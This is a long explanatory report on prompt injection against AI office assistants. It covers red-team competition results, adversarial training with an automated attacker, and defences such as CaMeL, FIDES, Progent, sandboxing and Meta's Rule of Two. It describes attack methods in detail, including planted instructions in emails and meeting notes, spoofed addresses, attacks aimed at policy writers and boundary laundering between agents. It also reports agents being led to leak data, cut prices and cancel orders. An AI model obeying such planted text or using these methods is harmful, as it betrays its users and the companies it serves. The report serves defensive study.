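To see how far attacks transfer, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets in the reruns, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model runs the office assistant would therefore do better to practise on the most resistant model he can find. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate the transfer.

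### How to read the competition's rates

Unlike the dishonest supplier, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters they normally run around their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection.

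That description overstates the models' resistance, because the attack success rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners. They also count as failures any attacks that participants tried but decided not to submit for judging. OpenAI later built a copy of the test and ran an automated attacker against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

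All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning switched off. In the reruns, only Kimi K2 was tested both with and without reasoning, and attacks on it worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. This is weak evidence of how reasoning would have affected the other models, particularly when attackers imitate their reasoning. Each attack also ran only once per model, although the same attack often gave a different result when repeated.

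Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. The hidden names and shared scoring rules make favouritism unlikely, but results from an organiser with no stake in them would be more conclusive.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even if an attack has only a 0.5% success rate, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

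If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 attempts, that is about 22% when p is 0.5% and about 99% when p is 8.5%. An attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance at the lower rate and only eight at the higher. Reducing a small p to a tenth of its value means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which helps if each attempt takes money or effort but helps much less if sending emails is free.

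Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 25% of the time on one task in five and never works on the rest. The average rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 40% chance of success within ten attempts on a randomly chosen task and over 99% within 100. The true figures are about 19% and 20%, because repeated attempts don't help on the tasks where the attack never works.

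Anthropic's published results show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer with extended thinking and no added safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for two later models. The tests differ, so the table compares each measured rate only with the prediction beside it.

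| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so the formula's figure is too low. In the Gray Swan competition, participants succeeded noticeably faster against some models once they had found a template that worked and reused it.

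An attacker who can target many assistants doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. If he sends a message to 10,000 assistants and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, he can expect 20 successes. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the actual number may then vary more. If all the assistants run the same model, for example, the message may work on a great many of them or on none.

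### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training did help when it generated new attacks against the model as the model improved. OpenAI now does something similar for prompt injection with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, which it trained at the same time. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to earn its reward. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red out of its products.

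An early version of GPT-Red discovered thought injection on its own. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that series. This suggests that once a developer knows about an attack strategy, training can greatly weaken it within a few model generations. OpenAI also says the training didn't reduce the model's other abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

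GPT-Red also successfully attacked a deployed agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation, then used it on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new product to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker can therefore develop an attack without access to the live system, as the supplier in the detector example might try to do.

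### Figures for newer models

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, which come from outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, which is the relevant figure for the office assistant.

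OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI used the same kind of automated attacker to train and evaluate Astra, so these results are better evidence of resistance to familiar attacks than to a new attacker who uses different methods.

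Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 come from a Gray Swan test that also covered other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Claude Mythos 5 in 2.6%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 5.9%, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. All these models faced the same test, so their rates can be fairly compared with each other, but not with OpenAI's own percentages. However, Gray Swan gave each developer the competition attacks that had succeeded against its own models. If a developer trained later models on those attacks, the later models may resist similar attacks better than new ones.

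Adding safeguards can change the success rate of attacks more than moving to a new model does. VentureBeat reported that, in tests of browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker in the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, where they lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Safeguards that stop most single attempts may therefore still leave an attacker who keeps trying with a good chance of success.

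Claude Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test covered only 129 environments. If those environments were a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce a perfect score about one time in 20. The Decoder's report on the result also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That month, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how OpenAI relies on continued testing and repair, using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent and fix them before outsiders exploit them.

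A model's attack success rate also varies with the test and setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 10.7% for the same model on another test in its table *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. A more useful figure for the office assistant would come from testers who attack it through its own email, calendar and web connectors, know which detector the company runs, and have time to practise against it.

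## How separating data from control limits what an attack can do

Training and filters aim to stop a model from obeying planted text. Other defences assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit what he can gain by it. They separate control (which tools to call and in what order) from data (the text and values that pass through those tools). If outsiders' text can reach only the data, it can't add an action that the manager's request didn't call for.

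### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the basic design in April 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern, because it divides the agent's work between two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and other trusted text, and it chooses the tool calls. The reader processes emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and has no tools. If the manager wants a colleague to have a summary of Harlow's email, the planner has software fetch the email, pass it to the reader and send the colleague the summary. The planner never receives the email's text.

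Planted text can still fool the model that reads it, but that model can only return text. An instruction to send out the customer list therefore never reaches a model that could act on it.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 papers on defences and describes several related designs. Some systems run each application in its own sandbox, so that text in one can't influence another. Others, such as Progent, check every tool call against a policy. A 2025 catalogue of design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues includes "plan-then-execute", in which an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside.

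### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, turns the two-model pattern into a working system. Its planner writes the plan as a Python program.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send Harlow's renewal proposal to the address in the notes of last week's meeting. The dishonest supplier also attended that meeting, and he emailed the notes to everyone. From her request and the tool descriptions, the planner might write this:

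```
notes    = search_mail("notes of last week's meeting with Harlow")
address  = ask_reader("Which address did Harlow give?", notes)
proposal = open_file("Harlow renewal proposal")
send_email(to=address, attachment=proposal)
```

The planner has now finished without seeing the notes. A program called an interpreter then runs the code one line at a time. The first line finds the supplier's email and stores the text as `notes`, with a label recording where it came from. The second gives that text to the reader and stores the answer as `address`, which inherits the label because the answer came from the notes. The third opens the proposal, whose label lists the people allowed to read it. Before running the last line, the interpreter compares the labels on `address` and `proposal` with the developer's security policy, then either sends the email or blocks it.

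If the supplier hid an instruction in the notes telling the reader to email him the customer list, the reader might try to obey it. But the reader's answer goes only into `address`, and no line of the program opens the customer list. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only paths already in the plan, and that only trusted information shaped the plan.

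The supplier would have more success if he listed his own address as Harlow's in the notes. The program would then run exactly as planned, and its last line would send him the proposal. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so the system has to use the labels to block it.

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to send an email | The manager's request | Yes | – |
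| `address` | The supplier's email | No | The people he emailed |
| `proposal` | The company's files | Yes | Company staff and Harlow |

A policy could block the email because an outsider supplied the address, or because the supplier isn't allowed to read the proposal. A policy that blocks every address taken from an outsider's email also blocks Harlow's real one, so the manager has to step in. Checking only the proposal's permitted readers would allow Harlow's real address and block the supplier's. But this works only if someone has already recorded Harlow's address as belonging to a permitted reader, and then the assistant had little need for the notes.

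### The rule that decides whether an action runs

Microsoft researchers state both checks formally in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system called FIDES. Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would break the rules for those labels. The idea is much older than language models, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work by Denning from 1976.

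An integrity label is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. A confidentiality label is the set S of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something from two sources, the system joins their labels, an operation written ⊔, and takes the more restrictive result:

- T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U
- S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂, the people who appear in both sets

For example, suppose the manager, the finance team and the lawyers may read Harlow's contract, and the manager, the finance team and the sales team may read the price list. Then only the manager and the finance team may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

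Let f be the choice of tool and x₁ to xₙ its arguments. I(x) is the integrity label of x, S(x) is the set of people who may read x, and R is the set of people who would receive what the tool sends. In its strictest form, the rule lets an action run only if

I(f) ⊔ I(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ I(xₙ) = T, and R ⊆ S(xᵢ) for every argument xᵢ that the tool sends.

In words, everything that shaped the action must be trusted, and every recipient must have permission to read what the action sends.

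Costa and colleagues explain that the condition on readers, used alone, limits the harm from an injection because data can go only to people with permission to read it, though the injection can still cause an action. They add that the condition on trust, used alone, allows data to go to someone without permission only when trusted text led to that decision, so the developer can assume the user intended it. A looser policy might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, so that the assistant can send a colleague a summary of a web page.

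Under the condition on trust, an ordinary agent that reads one outside email can take no important action for the rest of the task. Nobody can tell which of the model's later words the email influenced, so the system has to label them all U. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this restriction to a model that Biba published in 1977, in which anyone who reads low-integrity data drops to that level and may no longer authorise high-integrity actions.

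### How much the planner may learn

Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted values in named variables, but it hides only the values that would change the context's label. In a list of bank transactions, for example, it may leave the amounts and dates visible to the planner and hide a description that an outsider wrote.

How well this works depends on the task. The planner can forward the manager's three latest emails to a colleague without access to their contents. If the task is to send a summary instead, the reader can write it and the planner can send it, still without access to the text. An injection in the emails could make the summary wrong or empty, but couldn't change who receives it.

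Separating data from control is harder when the manager asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar entry. The planner now needs information from the emails to choose its next step. FIDES lets it ask the model that reads the emails a yes-or-no question, and software restricts the reply to "yes" or "no". A planted instruction can still change a "no" to a "yes", but the reply can't carry the instruction to the planner. Costa and colleagues therefore include each value's type in its label, so that a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted "yes" but block one based on untrusted free text.

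An attacker still has some influence. If a plan depends on ten yes-or-no answers that he controls, he can choose among 1,024 combinations, though the planner allowed for each of them in advance. The dishonest supplier could put an unwanted meeting in the manager's calendar with a single "yes", and the reader would take the meeting's time and participants from his email.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

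With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, also report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o and separated the effect of the policy checks from that of the two-model design. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded a few successes. The researchers excluded these because a check had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had altered only text. So the checks provided the full protection, and the two-model design made the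 agent more useful when the checks were on.

| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with the checks and 84% without them. Adding FIDES to an unprotected agent would therefore have lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points.

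Some of this loss came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored values or opening values unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were by design. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks required the planner to learn something from the data before choosing its next step. In many banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

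The perfect security result also depended on unusually good labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company labelling its own mailboxes and databases doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### An attacker who aims at the rules

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these defences mostly against fixed attacks, as they once did with filters. The team tested whether an adaptive attacker would do better against Progent, a defence whose developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

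Progent's language model can widen the policy as the agent gathers information, so the researchers attacked that model. Their planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary and already authorised step, so that the model would add it to the permitted list. They ran the test three times, using the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
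|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which did slightly worse on average than the standard one, probably because the gentler wording aimed at the policy writer was also less likely to move the agent. The test is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the low success rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. The researchers tried one handwritten template on a small model, with eight user tasks in each setting. They didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that Progent already allowed. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building its own security tools on this kind of defence.

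Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### INFUSE and agents that use a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for such defences. It is a benchmark for agents that work through a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. Its 40 tasks include fixing software and managing files, and its 56 attack scenarios include stealing keys and weakening security settings. The attacker's text appears in places such as file names, settings files and command output.

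The researchers tested two defences on five models, running 200 combinations of task and attack for each pairing of defence and model. One defence was a version of Progent that compared each command with a list of permitted operations drawn from the user's request. The other was a "CaMeL-style" control, which derived rules about commands and data from the request and didn't let outside text change those rules.

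| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
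| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither defence clearly reduced attacks on any model. The only change too large to put down to chance was an increase in attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. That model's low attack rate without Progent may be misleading, because a spending limit cut its runs short in the main benchmark. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured this.

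Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their adaptations. They didn't port CaMeL's interpreter or its separate reader, so in their version the model that read the planted text also chose the commands. The experiment therefore tested a gate on an ordinary agent's commands, without the separation that gives CaMeL control-flow integrity.

The scoring may also have understated the benefit. A language model judged the record of each run and counted an attack as successful if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The human reviewers who checked this judge had rules that counted unsuccessful attempts too. If the judge applied the same standard, an attack would have counted as successful whenever the agent's model tried to run the attacker's command, even if a gate blocked it.

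But the result does suggest that policies are harder to apply to shell commands than to separate tools. An email tool has a recipient field that a policy can check. In INFUSE every action is a shell command, and one command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere. Progent's software has to determine what a command will do before it can apply a rule, so a company can't assume that a policy written for separate tools will protect a coding agent equally well.

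By contrast, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reduced successful attacks in the same benchmark by 55% in its smaller version and 74% in its larger one. These attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues had defeated the model with adaptive ones. Training can evidently stop more fixed attacks than a partial gate does, but it can't guarantee that a forbidden action won't run.

### When the task depends on what an outsider wrote

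All these designs work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do, but often it doesn't. If the manager tells the assistant to deal with Harlow's email, the assistant has to read the email to find out whether to send a price list, move a meeting or correct an invoice.

Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and argue that most benchmarks contain too few of them. When a request already specifies every step, an agent can still do most of its work with a defence that keeps outside text away from the planner, so such benchmarks make the defence look more useful than it would be in an office. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of context-dependent task and tested eight defences on it. None was secure, useful and fast at once. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, or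 refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

*APEX* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so text from a tool determines where the money goes, even though the user authorised the payment. A rule that refuses any value from outside would block this payment. Checking where the number came from works better, because the agent can then accept the company's own payment records and refuse a stranger's email. But if Alice emailed her new number, the right number and a forged one could both arrive as untrusted text.

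*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that the problem is treating injections as instructions misplaced in data. The researchers wrote pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause and contained none of the usual attack phrases. Detectors told the two versions apart barely better than chance. The researchers also tested each scenario with one user who wanted the agent only to read and another who wanted it to act. The same sentence can be an attack for the first user and a legitimate basis for action for the second, so a label on the sentence alone cannot determine whether it is an attack.

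*ARGUS* (2026) proposes a different test. An agent may base a decision on outside text, but the whole chain of reasons behind the resulting action has to be benign. The test would let the assistant move Harlow's meeting at Harlow's request, but stop it from forwarding the customer list on instructions in a supplier's guide. It is less clear how the test would handle a false reason that looks exactly like a true one, such as a fake notice of new bank details. Fei and colleagues proved that a system with access only to the text can't distinguish a perfect forgery from a genuine notice.

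CaMeL and some other systems respond by asking the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues object that the attacker can then deceive the user, and that the requests wear the user down. They consider the deepest open problem in the field to be determining which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

### Several agents, and agents that operate a computer

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent took the user's request, one agent read a database, and another sent messages. The user asked for the job applications to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the applications to an outside email address.

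The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted line as data, and their plans didn't change. The coordinator then pasted the summary into a message telling the third agent to send it to Julie. That agent treats any message from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planner treated the planted line as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applications to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

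The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two compartments. One holds the instruction, which the receiving planner reads. The other holds values from tools, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels when sent.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% on GPT-4.1 to zero on GPT-5.5, though all the attacks were fixed in advance.

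On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks without attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because a planner had fixed its program before seeing any results. Sometimes an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for other dates, and the program continued because it didn't include a check for this.

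The same commitment is awkward for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a problem that Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues address in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). A planner that can't see a web page has to prepare branches for what the page might show, such as a login form or a cookie notice. Whoever controls the page can then influence which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the attacker only chooses among paths that the plan already contains. But if the planner has prepared one branch that renews a subscription and another that cancels it, a false message on the page could make the agent take the wrong one.

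### What a formal guarantee covers

A proof about one of these systems covers a defined set of events under stated assumptions. Control-flow integrity means untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, but it doesn't cover the values inside the calls, which also need a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their CaMeL agents without policies, to test control flow alone, so the supplier's false address for Harlow would have passed in their tests.

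FIDES protects confidentiality by guaranteeing a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the agent's stored data have the same public data but may contain different secrets. If the agent makes the same tool calls on both versions, their public data must still match afterwards. This means that no tool call copies a secret into a place where the attacker can read it.

This does not cover why the agent made those calls rather than others. Suppose the assistant invites Harlow to a signing meeting only if the board's private minutes approve the renewal. The invitation contains no word from the minutes, but Harlow learns the decision by receiving it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues chose not to forbid such flows, because doing so would prevent the agent from using almost any publicly visible tool after reading something private. Their model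 also leaves out side channels, such as the timing of requests.

Software faults can also weaken a guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two problems that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL. Its interpreter can leave a value labelled "trusted" when the value depends on an untrusted condition. It also retries programs that a policy has stopped, and the pattern of failures can reveal information. Multi-CaMeL inherits the first problem, but it doesn't retry failed programs.

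These systems are not designed to prevent some harms. A planted passage can still make the reader write a misleading summary, and the manager may act on it. An attacker can also try to stop the assistant from finishing its work, and Wang and colleagues found no protection against this in any of the 41 papers they reviewed.

The proofs also assume that certain inputs are trusted. For FIDES these include the user's messages and tool descriptions, so the guarantee does not cover poisoned tool descriptions like those tested in *MCPTox*. Notes saved between sessions would need to keep the labels of their source text. Labels can be wrong even within one conversation. If the manager copies a paragraph from the supplier's email into her own request, the system labels it as hers, and the planner will follow any instructions it contains.

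## How narrower permissions and human approval limit the damage

A company that can't rebuild its existing agent around a separate planner and labelled data can still restrict what the agent's access tokens let it reach, where it runs, which addresses it can contact and which actions it can take without a person's approval. Each of these measures limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, but also removes some of the convenience that led the company to connect the agent.

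### Least privilege and short-lived tokens

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives an invented example of what can happen without it. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every change comes from an agent the organisation trusts.

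The office assistant could hold a token that opens only Harlow's folder while it works on Harlow's renewal. A planted instruction could then expose Harlow's contract but no other customer's. An attacker would have as many routes through the assistant as before, but each would expose less data. However, someone has to decide in advance which folder each task needs, and the assistant stops when that choice is wrong.

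David C recommends a stricter rule, which came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has read the dishonest supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do himself, which doesn't include opening the customer list. The rule would stop most of the attacks described so far, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing Harlow's email with the company's private notes on Harlow, a task the manager may want done every day.

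The joint guidance also recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. At Drift, the intruder was still exporting data ten days after starting. If each token had lasted an hour, the intruder would have had to keep returning to Drift's systems for new ones. A refresh token stored beside the access token would undo much of this benefit, because the thief could use it to renew access. Short lifetimes also require a service that issues new tokens reliably, or long tasks will fail before they finish.

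If a service checks permissions only when the agent starts, the agent may keep access that the manager loses an hour later. The agencies therefore advise checking permissions on every request, which adds a step to each tool call.

### Separate agents for separate data

Dividing the work among agents blocks attacks that need two connectors, unless one agent can recruit another, as in the ServiceNow demonstration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise strict controls on anything that passes between agents.

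Suppose the email assistant can send the calendar assistant only a date, a time and a client's name from a fixed list. It can still pass on Harlow's meeting, but it can't pass on a planted paragraph. The supplier could still cause an unwanted meeting. The company also has to design a format for each kind of handover, and Harlow's remark that one guest uses a wheelchair won't reach the calendar unless the format has a field for it.

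### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network connections. A manipulated agent with unrestricted network connections could send out keys that give access to other computers, and unrestricted file access could let it escape the sandbox and gain network access.

OpenAI restricts its own Codex agents' internet access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The agents are also set to fetch web pages from OpenAI's cache, which helps against attacks like ShadowLeak, where the request for a page carried the stolen data.

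Data can still leak through approved destinations. According to Claude Code's documentation, any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through approved Microsoft services. An assistant that can email anyone can leak data without contacting an unapproved web address, so the company would have to limit recipients too. If it allowed only colleagues and existing clients, the manager would have to write to new clients herself.

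Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation. Some products leave the sandbox off until a user turns it on, as the security company Sophos reports of OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation also describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". Sophos also describes a tool called nono, which keeps credentials out of the agent's memory, but it suits developers working on their own machines better than agents that run remotely for long periods.

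### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these choices into a test that a developer can apply before building anything. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally

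An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. Applied to the office assistant, the rule gives these results:

| Task | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's email for the manager | Yes | Yes | No | Runs alone, if the summary can't load outside images |
| Compare hotels on the web, without company accounts or data | Yes | No | Yes | Runs alone |
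| Update the price list from the finance team's spreadsheet | No | Yes | Yes | Runs alone |
| Enter a meeting that Harlow proposed by email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |
| Send Harlow a document it asked for by email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |
| Change Harlow's bank details after an emailed notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval, and a telephone call |

The assistant can still read on the manager's behalf and work on the company's own material. It needs approval for any action prompted by an outsider's message, and this applies to much of an account manager's correspondence.

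Meta gives three ways to bring an email assistant within the rule. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which capabilities it has during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the supplier's contract. It must not regain that ability later in the session, because the web text is still in its context.

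In the first version of its diagram, Meta labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

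Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only if the developer recognises every sensitive system. The hotel assistant has no private data, but if it can submit forms, a planted instruction could make it book forty rooms in the company's name. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the booking site is then a sensitive system and the task needs approval, but a developer who thinks B covers only private data would miss this.

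An agent that reads untrusted text and has access to sensitive systems or private data can do harm even if it can't change data or communicate externally, because planted text can distort its summaries. Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes.

Saved notes are also a problem, because Meta counts the properties per session and treats a fresh context window as a new start. If the assistant saves a note while reading outside email, the harness may load that note into a later session that otherwise handles only trusted files. That session then has all three properties, even though nobody gave it an outside document. A developer could count saving a note as changing something, or treat every note as untrusted unless its source is on record.

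### How people answer permission requests

The Rule of Two passes the hardest tasks to a person, so it depends on how well people check them. According to an early Anthropic report, Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. But developers often reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so that rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

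Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured, and approving the prompt never ran the command.

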